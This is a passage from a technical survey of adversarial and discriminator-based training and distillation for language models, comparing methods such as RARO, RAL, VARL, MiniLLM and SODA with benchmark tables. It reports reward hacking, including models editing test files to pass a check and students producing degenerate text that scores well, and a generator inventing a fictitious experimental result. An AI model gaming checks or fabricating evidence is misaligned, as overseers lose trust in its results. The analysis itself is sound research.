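AAPA ("adversarially anchored preference alignment") has no two-player game, despite its name. POLAR never trains on the student's answers, so its score does not estimate the density ratio between this student and this teacher. Unlike in the failed test with a frozen discriminator, the main reward checks something real, the extra term has a maximum, and its recommended weight is only 0.0001 to 0.01.

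On two instruction-following benchmarks, adding the extra term to plain GRPO raised the average score of a 0.6B student from 74.1 to 79.6 and that of a 4B student from 86.9 to 88.2. Qian and colleagues highlight larger gains of 5.8 and 3.8 points, but those compare plain GRPO with a method that also has a supervised stage. When both methods have that stage, the gains are 2.5 and 0.9 points.

The controls raise doubts about whether the discriminator causes even these gains. Replacing POLAR with BGE-M3, a general text-similarity model, gave 78.9 on IFEval, one of the two benchmarks, compared with 78.7 for POLAR in the same test. With the 4B student, two rewards based only on answer length scored 88.2 and 89.7, compared with 88.5 for POLAR and 87.1 for ordinary GRPO. Results on other kinds of task were mixed. Staying close to a good reference answer seems to help here, but a simple measure of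 closeness may be enough.

The extra term also gave little protection against reward hacking. Qian and colleagues replaced the pass/fail check with a learned reward model. Between one third and two thirds of the way through training, the 0.6B student's instruction-following score fell from 42.0 to 16.7 without the term and from 43.8 to 19.6 with it.

### Adversarial training with access to the teacher's probabilities

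An adversary can still play a role when the teacher's probabilities are available. Jia (2024), in *Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models*, trains a network f that gives a value to each possible next word w after the text so far, y_<t. On the student's own answers, f learns to make this difference as large as possible:

E_{w∼p(·|y_<t)}[f(y_<t, w)] − f(y_<t, y_t)

The first term is the average value of the teacher's next word, and the second is the value of the word the student chose. A second network makes the corresponding comparison on the teacher's answers, and the student trains to reduce both differences. The student gets feedback on every word, whereas GAD gives one score to a whole answer. If f stays between −1 and 1, the total variation distance at each word, summed over the answer, limits the size of the difference.

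With a 7B teacher and a 3B student, the method scored 59.8 on Dolly under a GPT-4 judge, averaged over three seeds. SeqKD scored 50.2. MiniLLM, which minimises reverse KL directly using the teacher's probabilities, scored 58.7, and DistiLLM, the best non-adversarial method, scored 59.2. Most of the gain over SeqKD was therefore possible without an adversary when the student could learn from the teacher's probabilities on text the student had generated.

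## Learning from reference answers

Many collections of good work contain only the finished product, such as the result of a calculation without its steps or a poem without its drafts. A language model that learns from such a collection has to find its own reasoning. The methods below use the distribution of reference answers as the target. A discriminator learns to recognise reference answers, and reinforcement learning trains the model to find reasoning that leads to answers the discriminator accepts.

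### From imitating actions to imitating answers

The approach developed from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016 for agents that act step by step, such as simulated robots. The simplest way to imitate an expert is supervised learning, which trains the agent to predict the expert's action in each situation. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this method works poorly with few demonstrations because small errors add up, as they do with exposure bias in text generators.

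GAIL instead trains the agent to take each action in each situation as often as the expert does. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's situation–action pairs from the agent's. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D), as in the original GAN, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. A few demonstrations can be enough. Chirra and colleagues use ten per task and keep only every twentieth step of each.

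For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the whole answer is a single action. TextGAIL applied the idea to GPT-2, but it also trained the generator directly on human-written answers. Bou and colleagues point out that doing this for a reasoning model would also require human-written reasoning.

Hidden reasoning also makes maximum likelihood impractical. If z now stands for the reasoning that precedes an answer y to a prompt x, the probability of the answer is

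q(y|x) = Σ_z q(z, y|x)

The sum covers every text the model could write as its reasoning, which is far too many to compute. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid the sum by learning a reward r(x, y) that depends only on the prompt and the answer. If the generator maximises this reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model q₀, its best distribution is

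q(y|x) ∝ q₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

They then look for the reward under which this distribution makes the reference answers most likely. The gradient for the reward's parameters is

(1/β) × (average ∇r on reference answers − average ∇r on generated answers)

Each update raises the reward of reference answers and lowers the reward of generated ones, much as discriminator training does. The generator writes some reasoning and an answer, and the policy gradient makes both more or less likely depending on the answer's reward.

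In theory, this maximises likelihood, so it minimises forward KL and should favour coverage. But the derivation assumes the generator reaches its optimum before each change in the reward. In practice, the method alternates small updates and uses a different reward, so the derivation is only weak evidence that the practical method preserves variety.

The discriminator must see only the final answer, because the references come without reasoning and any visible reasoning would identify an answer as generated. Bou and colleagues give zero reward to answers in the wrong format and exclude them from the discriminator's training data, which stops stray reasoning from reaching the discriminator.

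### RARO: a critic that can declare a tie

Cai and colleagues call their method RARO, for relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization. One language model serves as both the generator and the discriminator, which they call the critic. Each round has five steps:

1. Take a batch of questions and let the model write 16 attempts at each.
2. Show the model each attempt beside the reference answer, without saying which is which. The model reasons in writing, then picks the one it believes is the reference or declares a tie.
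3. Give the attempt a reward of 1 if the critic mistook it for the reference, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. Give the critic a set of comparisons, half of them new and half from a store of all earlier attempts. It earns 1 for picking the reference, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake.
5. Update the model once with GRPO on both kinds of output.

The reward for a tie determines how confident the critic must be before it chooses. If its choice would be right with probability c, choosing gives an expected reward of c, so declaring a tie is better whenever c is below 0.55. Once the generator matches the target, no critic can be right more than half the time, so the best policy is always to declare a tie. Every attempt then receives a reward of 0.6, and the generator stops changing. Without ties, the critic would have to guess, which would add noise to the generator's rewards.

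An ideal critic's confidence depends on the density ratios of the two answers, as under the Bradley–Terry loss. But the generator receives only one of three verdicts, so most of the information in these ratios never reaches it.

The experiments covered three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In DeepMath, it solves problems from a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. In the poetry task, it writes a poem from a prompt. The references were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each. The table gives accuracy on Countdown and DeepMath and, for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the original. "Verified reward" means reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer.

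| Training method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised, answers only | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Supervised, with reasoning the model added to the references | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Preference training (DPO), references over the model's answers | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward for making the reference likely | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
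| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Verified reward | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO beat every other method that lacked a verifier. On Countdown it came close to training with the verified reward, and its accuracy rose to 61.3% without further training when it could use 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 2,048. On DeepMath it achieved only 55% to 60% of the improvement from the verified reward at all three model sizes tested. A critic can check a Countdown expression with simple arithmetic, but it may have to solve a DeepMath problem from scratch to judge an answer.

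When a question has one right answer, the paired comparison also gives the critic something like an answer key, because the critic sees both answers and can declare a tie whenever they match. But matching answers can't explain all the ties. In the DeepMath run with the 1.5B model, the critic declared a tie in about 70% of comparisons, while the model's accuracy was only 41%, so many ties probably reflected uncertainty.

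Cai and colleagues also removed one component at a time from the 1.5B DeepMath run, which scored 41.3% when complete. Without the replayed comparisons, the generator cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, and accuracy fell to 35.4%. Removing the critic's written reasoning made it output a tie every time and lowered accuracy to 35.9%. Both results are close to the 35.7% from supervised training. Judging one answer at a time gave 36.9%, removing the tie option gave 38.6%, and using two separate models gave 39.4%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the last two differences from the complete run may be due to chance.

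The poetry result depends on GPT-5's preferences, and a win rate doesn't measure how varied the poems are. Training was also less stable on poetry, with the rewards of both the generator and the discriminator swinging up and down.

### RAL: a separate judge

Bou and colleagues made the opposite choice in most of these cases. In their method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), the discriminator is a separate model, which they call the judge. It reads one answer at a time and, without reasoning first, outputs a single token, A for a reference or B for a generated answer. The probability of A is the generator's only reward, apart from the format check. If the judge were ideal, training on this reward would reduce KL(p‖m).

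A separate judge can be much larger than the generator, but it can also become too accurate too early. After a warm-up period, RAL therefore skips the judge's update whenever a running average of the judge's accuracy is above a threshold of 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. After 20 or 50 skipped updates in a row, RAL updates the judge anyway.

The hardest experiment also used a store of past answers and a second copy of the judge to stabilise training. The second copy computed the rewards and moved 0.5% of the way towards the trained copy at each update. At that rate, it takes about 138 updates to close half of a gap between the two, so a sudden change in the trained judge reaches the generator gradually.

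Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks with checkable answers, using the checks only to measure the results:

- **Multiplication.** A generator with 0.6 billion parameters multiplies two four-digit numbers.
- **Countdown-Code.** A 1.7B generator writes an arithmetic expression into a small program so that it reaches a given number.
- **Molecular formulas.** An 8B generator reads a molecule in SMILES, a text notation, and works out its formula. For ethanol, it should turn CCO into C2H6O.

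| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers only | 0.005 | 0.449 | **0.945** |
| Verified reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verified reward × judge | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge the size of the generator | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | **0.949** (4B) | **0.878** (32B) | 0.816 (32B) |

The figures are accuracies, except for Countdown-Code, where a readable solution that fails still earns 0.2. If nearly all solutions are readable, a score of 0.878 means that about 85% are correct.

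Supervised training failed at multiplication because the model had to give the product without working it out. It did best on molecular formulas, where explicit reasoning seems to matter less. RAL's lead over the verified reward was also largest on that task. When all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, a pass/fail reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but the judge can still score some answers above others. It tended to give higher scores to answers with smaller errors.

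The judge's size mattered most on Countdown-Code. Small judges stopped improving the generator or made it worse, the 14B judge came close to the verified reward, and the 32B judge overtook it after 4,000 steps. The 32B judge is about 19 times the size of the generator, so training takes a lot of compute, but the finished generator runs without the judge.

On multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50%, the value expected at the game's equilibrium. GAD's discriminator stayed near 90%. A product has only one correct value, so a generator that multiplies correctly reproduces the reference exactly, with no difference in style for the judge to detect.

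RAL beats the verified reward only slightly on the first two tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. RAL also trained for longer than the baselines, and each method's score is from the checkpoint that did best on the test questions. The judge also received information beyond the reference answers. Its instructions for multiplication described option A as an "exact-product reference", and those for Countdown-Code listed the rules for a valid solution. Only the molecular-formula instructions left out such hints.

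Damani and colleagues found that a discriminator alone did not improve accuracy on program repair or on their version of Countdown-Code. Their discriminator was the same size as the generator, but size can't fully explain the result, because RAL reached 0.718 with a judge of equal size. Training length was probably a factor. Their Countdown-Code run made one pass through 15,000 examples, or about 117 updates, while RAL's 4,000 steps amount to 17 passes. About 10% of Damani and colleagues' demonstrations also contained cheating, which made correctness harder to infer.

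### A test of variety

RAL's next experiment was directly about variety. The references were 5,000 abstracts of biomedical papers. The prompt was always the same request for a plausible research abstract and didn't mention biomedicine, so the 8B generator had to learn the field from its rewards.

For comparison, Bou and colleagues trained the same generator against a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku was given one real and one generated abstract, told that the real one was biomedical, and asked to pick it out. The generator earned 1 if Haiku picked the generated abstract and 0 otherwise. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, which is ecology rather than biomedicine. The wording still varied, but the two examples printed in the paper both describe a 28-day exposure and oysters with a mean shell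 length of 57.2 mm.

With a 14B judge that trained alongside the generator, nearly all abstracts became biomedical. Their diversity fell at first and then returned to about its starting level, as the density ratio predicts. Once most generated abstracts are about oysters and hardly any real ones are, a judge that is still training learns to identify the generated ones by topic alone and lowers their reward, which a frozen judge never does.

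However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of freezing. The two judges were different models, and they also differed in whether they compared pairs or scored single abstracts, and in whether the reward was pass/fail or a probability. A cleaner control would train the 14B judge for a while and then freeze it. GAD does support the same conclusion, since training against its frozen discriminator led to answers four times the teacher's length.

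The single prompt also made coverage unusually easy to learn, because the judge was trained on thousands of real answers to the same request and could learn how common each topic should be. GAD's discriminator had only one teacher answer per prompt.

The diversity measure is less informative than it looks. An embedding model turns each abstract into a vector that represents its meaning, and the measure is the average cosine distance between pairs of vectors. If every vector has length one, then for a large sample this average equals

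1 − |v̄|²

where v̄ is the mean of all the vectors. The measure therefore depends only on how long the mean vector is, and very different collections can have the same value.

The average distance between abstracts is a poor way to count topics. Suppose a collection has k equally common topics, any two topics are a distance d apart, and abstracts on the same topic have identical vectors. The average distance is d(1 − 1/k). A generator that went from 1,000 topics to ten would therefore lower it only from 0.999d to 0.9d, or about 10%. Differences between abstracts on the same topic would make the drop even smaller.

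The measure can detect a collapse onto oysters, but it can't show whether the generator covers most of biomedicine or only a few dozen subjects. A return to the starting level also means only that the outputs are about as varied as the untrained generator's, and the variety of the real abstracts may differ. Better tests would be to compare how often each subfield appears in the generated and real abstracts, or to search for near-duplicates, as Arora and Zhang did with generated faces.

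### Grant abstracts and human readers

The last RAL experiment used a task whose answers no program can check. A 32B generator was given the title of a research grant from the US National Institutes of Health and wrote the abstract. The judge was a 235B model, and the references were about 20,000 abstracts from the 2026 financial year.

Evaluators saw a paper's title with two abstracts, one real and one generated, and had to identify the generated one. The human evaluators held or were studying for doctorates in biomedical fields, and five language models took the same test. The table shows how often evaluators chose wrongly. A rate of 50% would mean they could not tell the abstracts apart.

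| Source of the abstract | People fooled | Language models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Same generator before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| Supervised training | – | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The untrained generator already fooled people more often than the leading commercial models did, so this test does not measure general ability. RAL's result with human judges has a margin of error of nine points either way. If the untrained generator's margin is similar, RAL's 11-point gain over it could be due to chance. The improvement against language-model judges is much larger than that margin, but those judges still identified RAL's abstracts in 65% of pairs.

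The commercial models received only the instructions, whereas RAL had learned from thousands of examples. Supervised training used the same examples as RAL, so it is the fairer comparison, but only language models judged its abstracts. People might have rated them much higher.

To imitate these abstracts well, the generator also has to invent evidence. Real applicants often describe preliminary findings, so the judge may reward them, but the generator receives only the title. One of its abstracts reports that a new treatment protected mice from kidney injury better than a leading drug candidate. The experiment never took place, but the abstract fooled all five language models and most of the human evaluators. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the generator and the judge real results.

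Training was unstable even with the added safeguards. The judge's accuracy stayed high on stored abstracts, but on new ones it repeatedly fell and recovered as the generator found new ways to fool the judge. The generator's success against the language-model evaluators also fluctuated.

### Keeping the discriminator from learning style

A discriminator may learn to identify reference answers by their length, layout or characteristic phrases rather than by their quality. Bou and colleagues argue that such cues stop working during training. Once the generator's answers match the references in length, for example, the discriminator can no longer use length to tell them apart and has to rely on deeper differences.

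That is true of an ideal discriminator, but training does not always get past the first stage. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories kept alternating between longer and shorter. Giving the discriminator only short descriptions of the stories made training more stable and improved the results.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) changes the labels instead. Its discriminator scores the reasoning as well as the answer, so training it requires expert reasoning. The positive examples are the expert's solutions plus any of the model's own solutions that reach the same final answer. The negatives are the model's other solutions plus expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign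 turned into a minus. Both the model's style and the expert's style appear in the positives and the negatives, so recognising who wrote a solution no longer helps the discriminator much in classifying it.

The change raised a 3B model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 31% of problems when all expert text counted as positive and all model text as negative, and 56% when labels depended on agreement with the expert's answer. The correlation between a solution's reward and its correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 with the corrupted solutions added. The reward's correlation with format fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The corruptions made the discriminator better at ranking solutions but hardly changed the model's accuracy.

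Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing final answers. On school mathematics, a verifier performs the same check, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as verifier-free. A verified reward still did better than the learned reward in all nine of their combinations of model and dataset, while the learned reward beat supervised training in seven.

The new labels also change what the generator learns. With the original labels, an ideal discriminator estimates p/q and so penalises any kind of answer the generator gives too often. The new labels count a correct solution in the generator's own style as positive, however often the generator repeats it. The discriminator then tests for correctness and does little to push the generator to match the variety of the expert's answers.

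### Multiplying the score by a verifier

Damani and colleagues keep checking correctness separate from judging how human an answer looks. Their method, VARL, multiplies the result of a pass/fail check by the discriminator's probability that the answer is human, so a wrong answer gets no reward however human it looks. The discriminator trains only on answers that pass, so it has to learn how correct machine answers differ from human ones instead of relying on errors to tell them apart.

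The first test was repairing faulty programs. Reinforcement learning with the check alone tended to rewrite programs from scratch, even though the prompt asked for corrections. Training with the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not make more programs work. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and the sizes of its edits closely matched those of human programmers.

For stories, the "verifier" was a language model that compared each story with a human one. Training on its verdicts alone gave the highest win rate but made the stories less varied. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, slightly below the highest, and its stories stayed much closer to the human mix.

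Damani and colleagues measured that mix by labelling 200 stories on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pace, and comparing how often each label occurred in human and generated stories. Unlike average embedding distance, this measure compares the generator with its target. But it treats each feature separately, so it would not detect the problem if a generator wrote the right share of comedies and the right share of slow stories but never wrote a slow comedy.

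In their third task, a version of Countdown-Code, the model could cheat the check by editing the test file. Training with the check alone led to widespread cheating, and adding KL penalties towards the supervised model left the cheating rate above 96%. Under VARL, cheating began to spread around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating probably fell because edited test files had become an easy way to identify generated answers.

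The final rate is lower than imitation alone would predict. Since 10% of the demonstrations cheated, an ideal discriminator would start to favour cheating once the generator cheated only 1% of the time. The generator may have sampled cheating too rarely, in too short a run, for that reward to have much effect. If so, this is the familiar loss of a rare mode, which was useful here.

Adding the two scores worked about as well as multiplying them for program repair, but worse for Countdown-Code, because a cheating answer still earned the full reward from the check. Addition is safer when the check is hard to cheat. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adds an exact-match reward to a discriminator's average score for short slices of the reasoning. The discriminator is rewarded partly for giving scores that agree with whether the final answer is right, which again ties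 it to correctness and not only to style. This training raised a 7B model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 54.0% to 61.3%.

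## Reaching the same regions without a discriminator

GAD's discriminator estimates log p(y)/q(y), and the student learns from that estimate. A developer can sometimes get the same information without a discriminator. The developer can compute both probabilities if the teacher has open weights, or use the student's own probabilities in place of the discriminator if only the teacher's text is available.

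### Reverse KL from the teacher's probabilities

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, minimise reverse KL on text that the student writes. The teacher reads the student's answer and gives a probability for every word in it. The reward for the word at position t adds up the log ratios from that word to the end:

R_t = Σ_{s≥t} log [p(y_s | y_<s, x) / q(y_s | y_<s, x)]

A policy gradient then makes words with high rewards more likely. For the first word, R_t is the log density ratio of the whole answer, which is what an ideal GAD discriminator would estimate. Each later word gets its own R_t, so the feedback is more precise than a single score for the whole answer.

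Gu and colleagues chose reverse KL because a teacher's answers to open-ended prompts have more modes than a small student can represent. A student that tries to cover them all will write text that the teacher almost never would, whereas a mode-seeking student can concentrate on answers it can produce correctly. Their results fit this explanation. Forward and reverse KL performed about equally well when the reference answers had five tokens or fewer, but reverse KL did better on longer answers, which have more modes to cover.

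Exact probabilities did not prevent reward hacking. Without stabilising measures, reverse KL still fell during training, but the student wrote short, repetitive or meaningless strings to which the teacher assigned high probability. Reverse KL itself can favour such outputs. Suppose the teacher leaves an answer empty 1% of the time. A student that always does so has a reverse KL of log 100, or 4.6. A student that writes sensible 200-token answers with a reverse KL of 0.05 per token has a total of 10. Minimising reverse KL therefore favours the empty answers unless the student can imitate the teacher more closely.

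*MiniLLM* averages the later rewards over the remaining length and, during training, draws each word from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. It also computes the expected reward of the next word exactly, to reduce noise. With a 125M student, the full method scored 24.6 on Dolly by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The score fell to 14.7 without length averaging, 20.4 without teacher mixing and 23.7 without the exact calculation.

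On the same test set, GPT-4 scored a 7B student trained with MiniLLM at 76.4% of the reference answers' total, compared with 73.6% for SeqKD and 79.0% for the 13B teacher. Jia's adversarial method scored only slightly higher than MiniLLM, so a discriminator seems to add little once the teacher's probabilities are available.

The evidence on variety is thinner. In the conference version, Gu and colleagues (2024) report that 99.0% of four-word sequences in MiniLLM's Dolly answers were distinct, against 99.3% for SeqKD. The loss on real answers, which rises when a student gives them low probability, was 3.95 for MiniLLM and 3.91 for SeqKD. Both differences are small, but MiniLLM was also trained on ordinary text with a likelihood loss, which may have helped keep them small. Gu and colleagues did not measure how many different answers the student could give to one prompt, arguing that one correct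 answer is enough for many applications.

### When reverse KL lowers entropy

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, studied how each divergence changes the randomness of a student's next word. For forward KL they proved an exact result. A language model's last layer produces a logit for every word, and training can scale all the logits up or down together. At a minimum of the loss, a slight rescaling makes no difference, which is possible only if the average logit is the same under the student's probabilities as under the teacher's. It follows that, averaged over the training contexts,

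H(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

A student that cannot match its teacher therefore ends up more random than the teacher, by exactly the remaining divergence. Likelihood training minimises the same loss, and the entropy of the OLMo 2 language models closely matched their loss on the data they were last trained on. A fully trained SeqKD student should have the same excess randomness, which may be one reason likelihood-trained models often write better at a temperature below 1.

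Reverse KL has no such identity. It equals the score from SeqGAN's synthetic test, −E_{w∼q}[log p(w)], minus the student's entropy, H(q). Minimising the score moves the student towards the teacher's most likely words, while the entropy term makes its choices more random. Zucchet and Linderman tested how these two effects balance in a small network learning a separate next-word distribution for each of many contexts. Reverse KL usually left the student less random than the teacher. But when there were too many contexts to learn, or when the teacher spread its probability over many words, the student became more random than the teacher. When the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, the score differs little between words, so the entropy term dominates.

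They found no such reversal on average in large language models. They distilled three Qwen3 teachers into a 0.6B student on mathematics problems, applying each divergence to both the student's own text and the teacher's. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every combination. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, with an effect a third to a half as large as that of the choice of divergence. So the narrowing comes from reverse KL, not from training on the student's own text, although each curve is a single run.

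These experiments compare the two models one token at a time and ignore how each token affects the rest of the answer, which MiniLLM and GAD take into account. Entropy per token is also a poor measure of coverage. If a student drops one of two equally likely ways to solve a problem, its entropy over the whole answer falls by log 2, or about 0.69 nats. In a 300-token answer, that is about 0.002 nats per token, too little to see in a plot of average entropy.

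The entropy term also distinguishes reverse KL from ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) attributes GRPO's loss of variety to reverse KL, because maximising a reward without an entropy term amounts to minimising reverse KL to a target that contains only the highest-reward answer. But forward KL to that target has the same solution, so the missing entropy term is a better explanation than the direction of the divergence. The paper's remedy makes the model's relative preferences among sampled answers follow the rewards more gradually. This raised solution quality on hard optimisation problems from 40.1% to 43.9%, but can't restore an answer that the model never samples.

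### The gradient that narrows outputs

Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, identify a specific way in which reverse KL makes a student overconfident. They single out the target word m and divide the loss into two parts:

KL(q‖p) = KL(q̃‖p̃) + (1 − q_m) KL(q̂‖p̂)

The first part compares only the probability of m with the combined probability of all other words. The second compares how the two models divide the remainder among those other words. Its weight, 1 − q_m, shrinks as the student becomes more confident in m, so the student can reduce the loss by raising q_m and leave the other words wrong. The gradient of the second part with respect to m's logit is

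−q_m(1 − q_m) KL(q̂‖p̂)

This is never positive, so gradient descent on this part pushes the logit up or leaves it alone.

The earlier target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.02 and 0.38. A student that gives them 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 has the right probability for A, but its loss is 0.33 because it gives B too much and C too little. If it can't correct the balance between B and C, the loss is lowest when A's probability rises to about 0.77. A student with enough capacity would eventually correct B and C and return A to 0.60, but a smaller one may stay overconfident in A.

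The correction, called DRKL, replaces the weight 1 − q_m with a constant, which is 0.5 in the main experiments. Errors among the other words then no longer affect the target word's logit. These errors also count for more when the student is confident, with 50 times the old weight at q_m = 0.99. The loss still reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher.

In one comparison, the student's average confidence was 0.75 after forward KL and 0.91 after reverse KL, which was higher than the teacher's. The share of distinct word pairs was 0.755 with forward KL and 0.600 with reverse KL. DRKL raised it to only 0.622, recovering about a seventh of the loss. But reverse KL did not reduce variety as measured by Self-BLEU, which rises when outputs repeat one another. Self-BLEU was 0.35 for forward KL, 0.34 for reverse KL and 0.325 for DRKL.

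DRKL also improved quality, raising average ROUGE-L over plain reverse KL by 0.4 points for Qwen3 and Llama students and by 2.0 for an OPT student. Changing the weight of the second part while keeping its link to q_m did not produce this gain, which supports Luong and colleagues' account of the cause. Their diversity figures do not show which of the teacher's possible answers each student had lost.

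### Using the student as its own discriminator

None of these losses can be computed from the teacher's text alone. One alternative is to keep querying the teacher. Cui and colleagues describe OVD, a resource-intensive method in which the teacher repeatedly scores the student's answers. According to *TAD* (2026), ROPD turns the differences between teacher and student answers into a scoring rubric for each prompt. Such graders can judge whether an answer is right, but they have no built-in mechanism for lowering its score when the student gives it too often.

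Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs only pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a simpler way to learn from human preferences. It starts from the same formula as RARO: with a KL penalty of strength β towards a reference model q_ref, the best generator for a reward r is proportional to q_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r = β log[q(y|x)/q_ref(y|x)], plus a constant for each prompt. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the constant and leaves a loss on the student itself:

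−log σ(β log[q(y⁺|x)/q_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[q(y⁻|x)/q_ref(y⁻|x)])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. GAD trains its discriminator with the same loss, but uses the output of a separate network in place of the scaled log ratio. DPO trains the student itself to tell the answers apart, so it needs no separate discriminator or policy gradient.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. It can therefore fall while the teacher's answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, and the loss provides no information about those.

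### SPIN and its fixed point

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) turns this loss into a repeated game called SPIN. In each round, the current student q_t writes answers to the training prompts. A new student then learns to prefer the target answers to q_t's answers, with q_t as the reference. The new student is the discriminator in that round and becomes the generator in the next, where it writes the negatives.

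If training reaches the optimum in each round and the model can represent it, the next student is

q_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ q_t(y|x) · (p(y|x)/q_t(y|x))^(1/β)

When q_t equals the target, the ratio is 1 everywhere and nothing changes, so the target distribution is the fixed point, as in a GAN. With β = 1, a single perfect round would reach it. In general, each round multiplies the log density ratio by 1 − 1/β, apart from a constant, so β = 2 halves the error. With β below ½, the student overshoots by more each time, and the fixed point is stable only if training stops well short of each round's optimum. Chen, Deng and colleagues recommend a larger coefficient as the student approaches the target.

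The experiments started from a 7B model already trained on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by OpenAI models, and used 50,000 of its prompts. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2. Further supervised training on the same collection added less than one point. The first round alone did about as well as ordinary DPO with 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4. The benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so the gains show that the model learned more from existing answers, but they don't show whether it matched the variety of those answers.

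### SODA's single snapshot

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, reduce the procedure to one comparison. They use the same GPT-5-Chat answers as GAD:

1. Let the untouched student, q₀, write one answer to each of about 192,000 prompts, and save these answers.
2. Train the student on the teacher's answers for three epochs. Call the result q_w.
3. Train for one more epoch with the DPO loss, using the teacher's answer as y⁺, the saved answer as y⁻, q_w as the reference and a β of 0.1.

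The table gives average GPT-4o scores over the four test sets used for GAD. The teacher's average is 50.3.

| Student | SeqKD | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.5 | 48.7 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7 | 49.7 | 51.3 |

SODA scored higher than GAD in 14 of the 16 combinations of student and test set, tied in one and scored lower in one. Training the 7B student on eight H100 processors took about 4 hours with SODA instead of 40 with GAD, and used 27% less memory per processor (36.6 GB instead of 50.4 GB). Generating the saved answers took less than half an hour on four processors.

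The saved answers have to come from the student itself. Taking the negatives from a model in another family lowered the LMSYS scores of the two 3B students by about one point. Using deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini lowered them by 1.5 and 2.2 points, which erased almost all of one student's advantage over SeqKD and left the other below SeqKD.

### Is adversarial training unnecessary?

Chen, Wang and colleagues' results support the claim that, on chat prompts, students with 3 to 8 billion parameters can get scores from GPT-4o comparable to GAD's without adversarial training. This is narrower than their conclusion that adversarial training is "unnecessary to achieve effective distribution alignment". They expect their method to work less well for students of around 72 billion parameters or more, whose own answers may be as good as the teacher's and so make poor negatives.

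The comparison with GAD is also indirect, because the SODA paper takes GAD's scores from Ye and colleagues' paper instead of retraining GAD. Small gaps may therefore come from differences between the two evaluations. The 0.1-point gap for the smallest Qwen student means little, but the 1.6-point gap for the 8B Llama student is harder to dismiss. A second judge would help, since GAD's lead over SeqKD varied considerably from judge to judge.

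The scores also do not measure alignment with the teacher's distribution. Two of the SODA students scored higher than the teacher, as did the largest GAD student. The evaluation used greedy decoding, which gives one answer per prompt, so it does not measure coverage. The paper reports that SODA raised the Llama student's "activation entropy" from 2.08 to 2.19, but this describes the spread of values inside the network, not the variety of its answers.

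In theory, SODA's loss does not even aim at the teacher's distribution. The argument behind SPIN's formula gives its ideal solution as

q(y|x) ∝ q_w(y|x) · (p(y|x)/q₀(y|x))^10

The exponent is 1/β, which is 10 in this example. Suppose the teacher gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, the untouched student gives them with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the warmed-up student already matches the teacher exactly. The teacher gives C four times as often as the untouched student did, so C's weight grows by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. The ideal student would then answer C more than 99.9% of the time. SODA would not correct this because its saved answers never change, whereas a GAD discriminator would stop rewarding C as soon as the student gave it too often.

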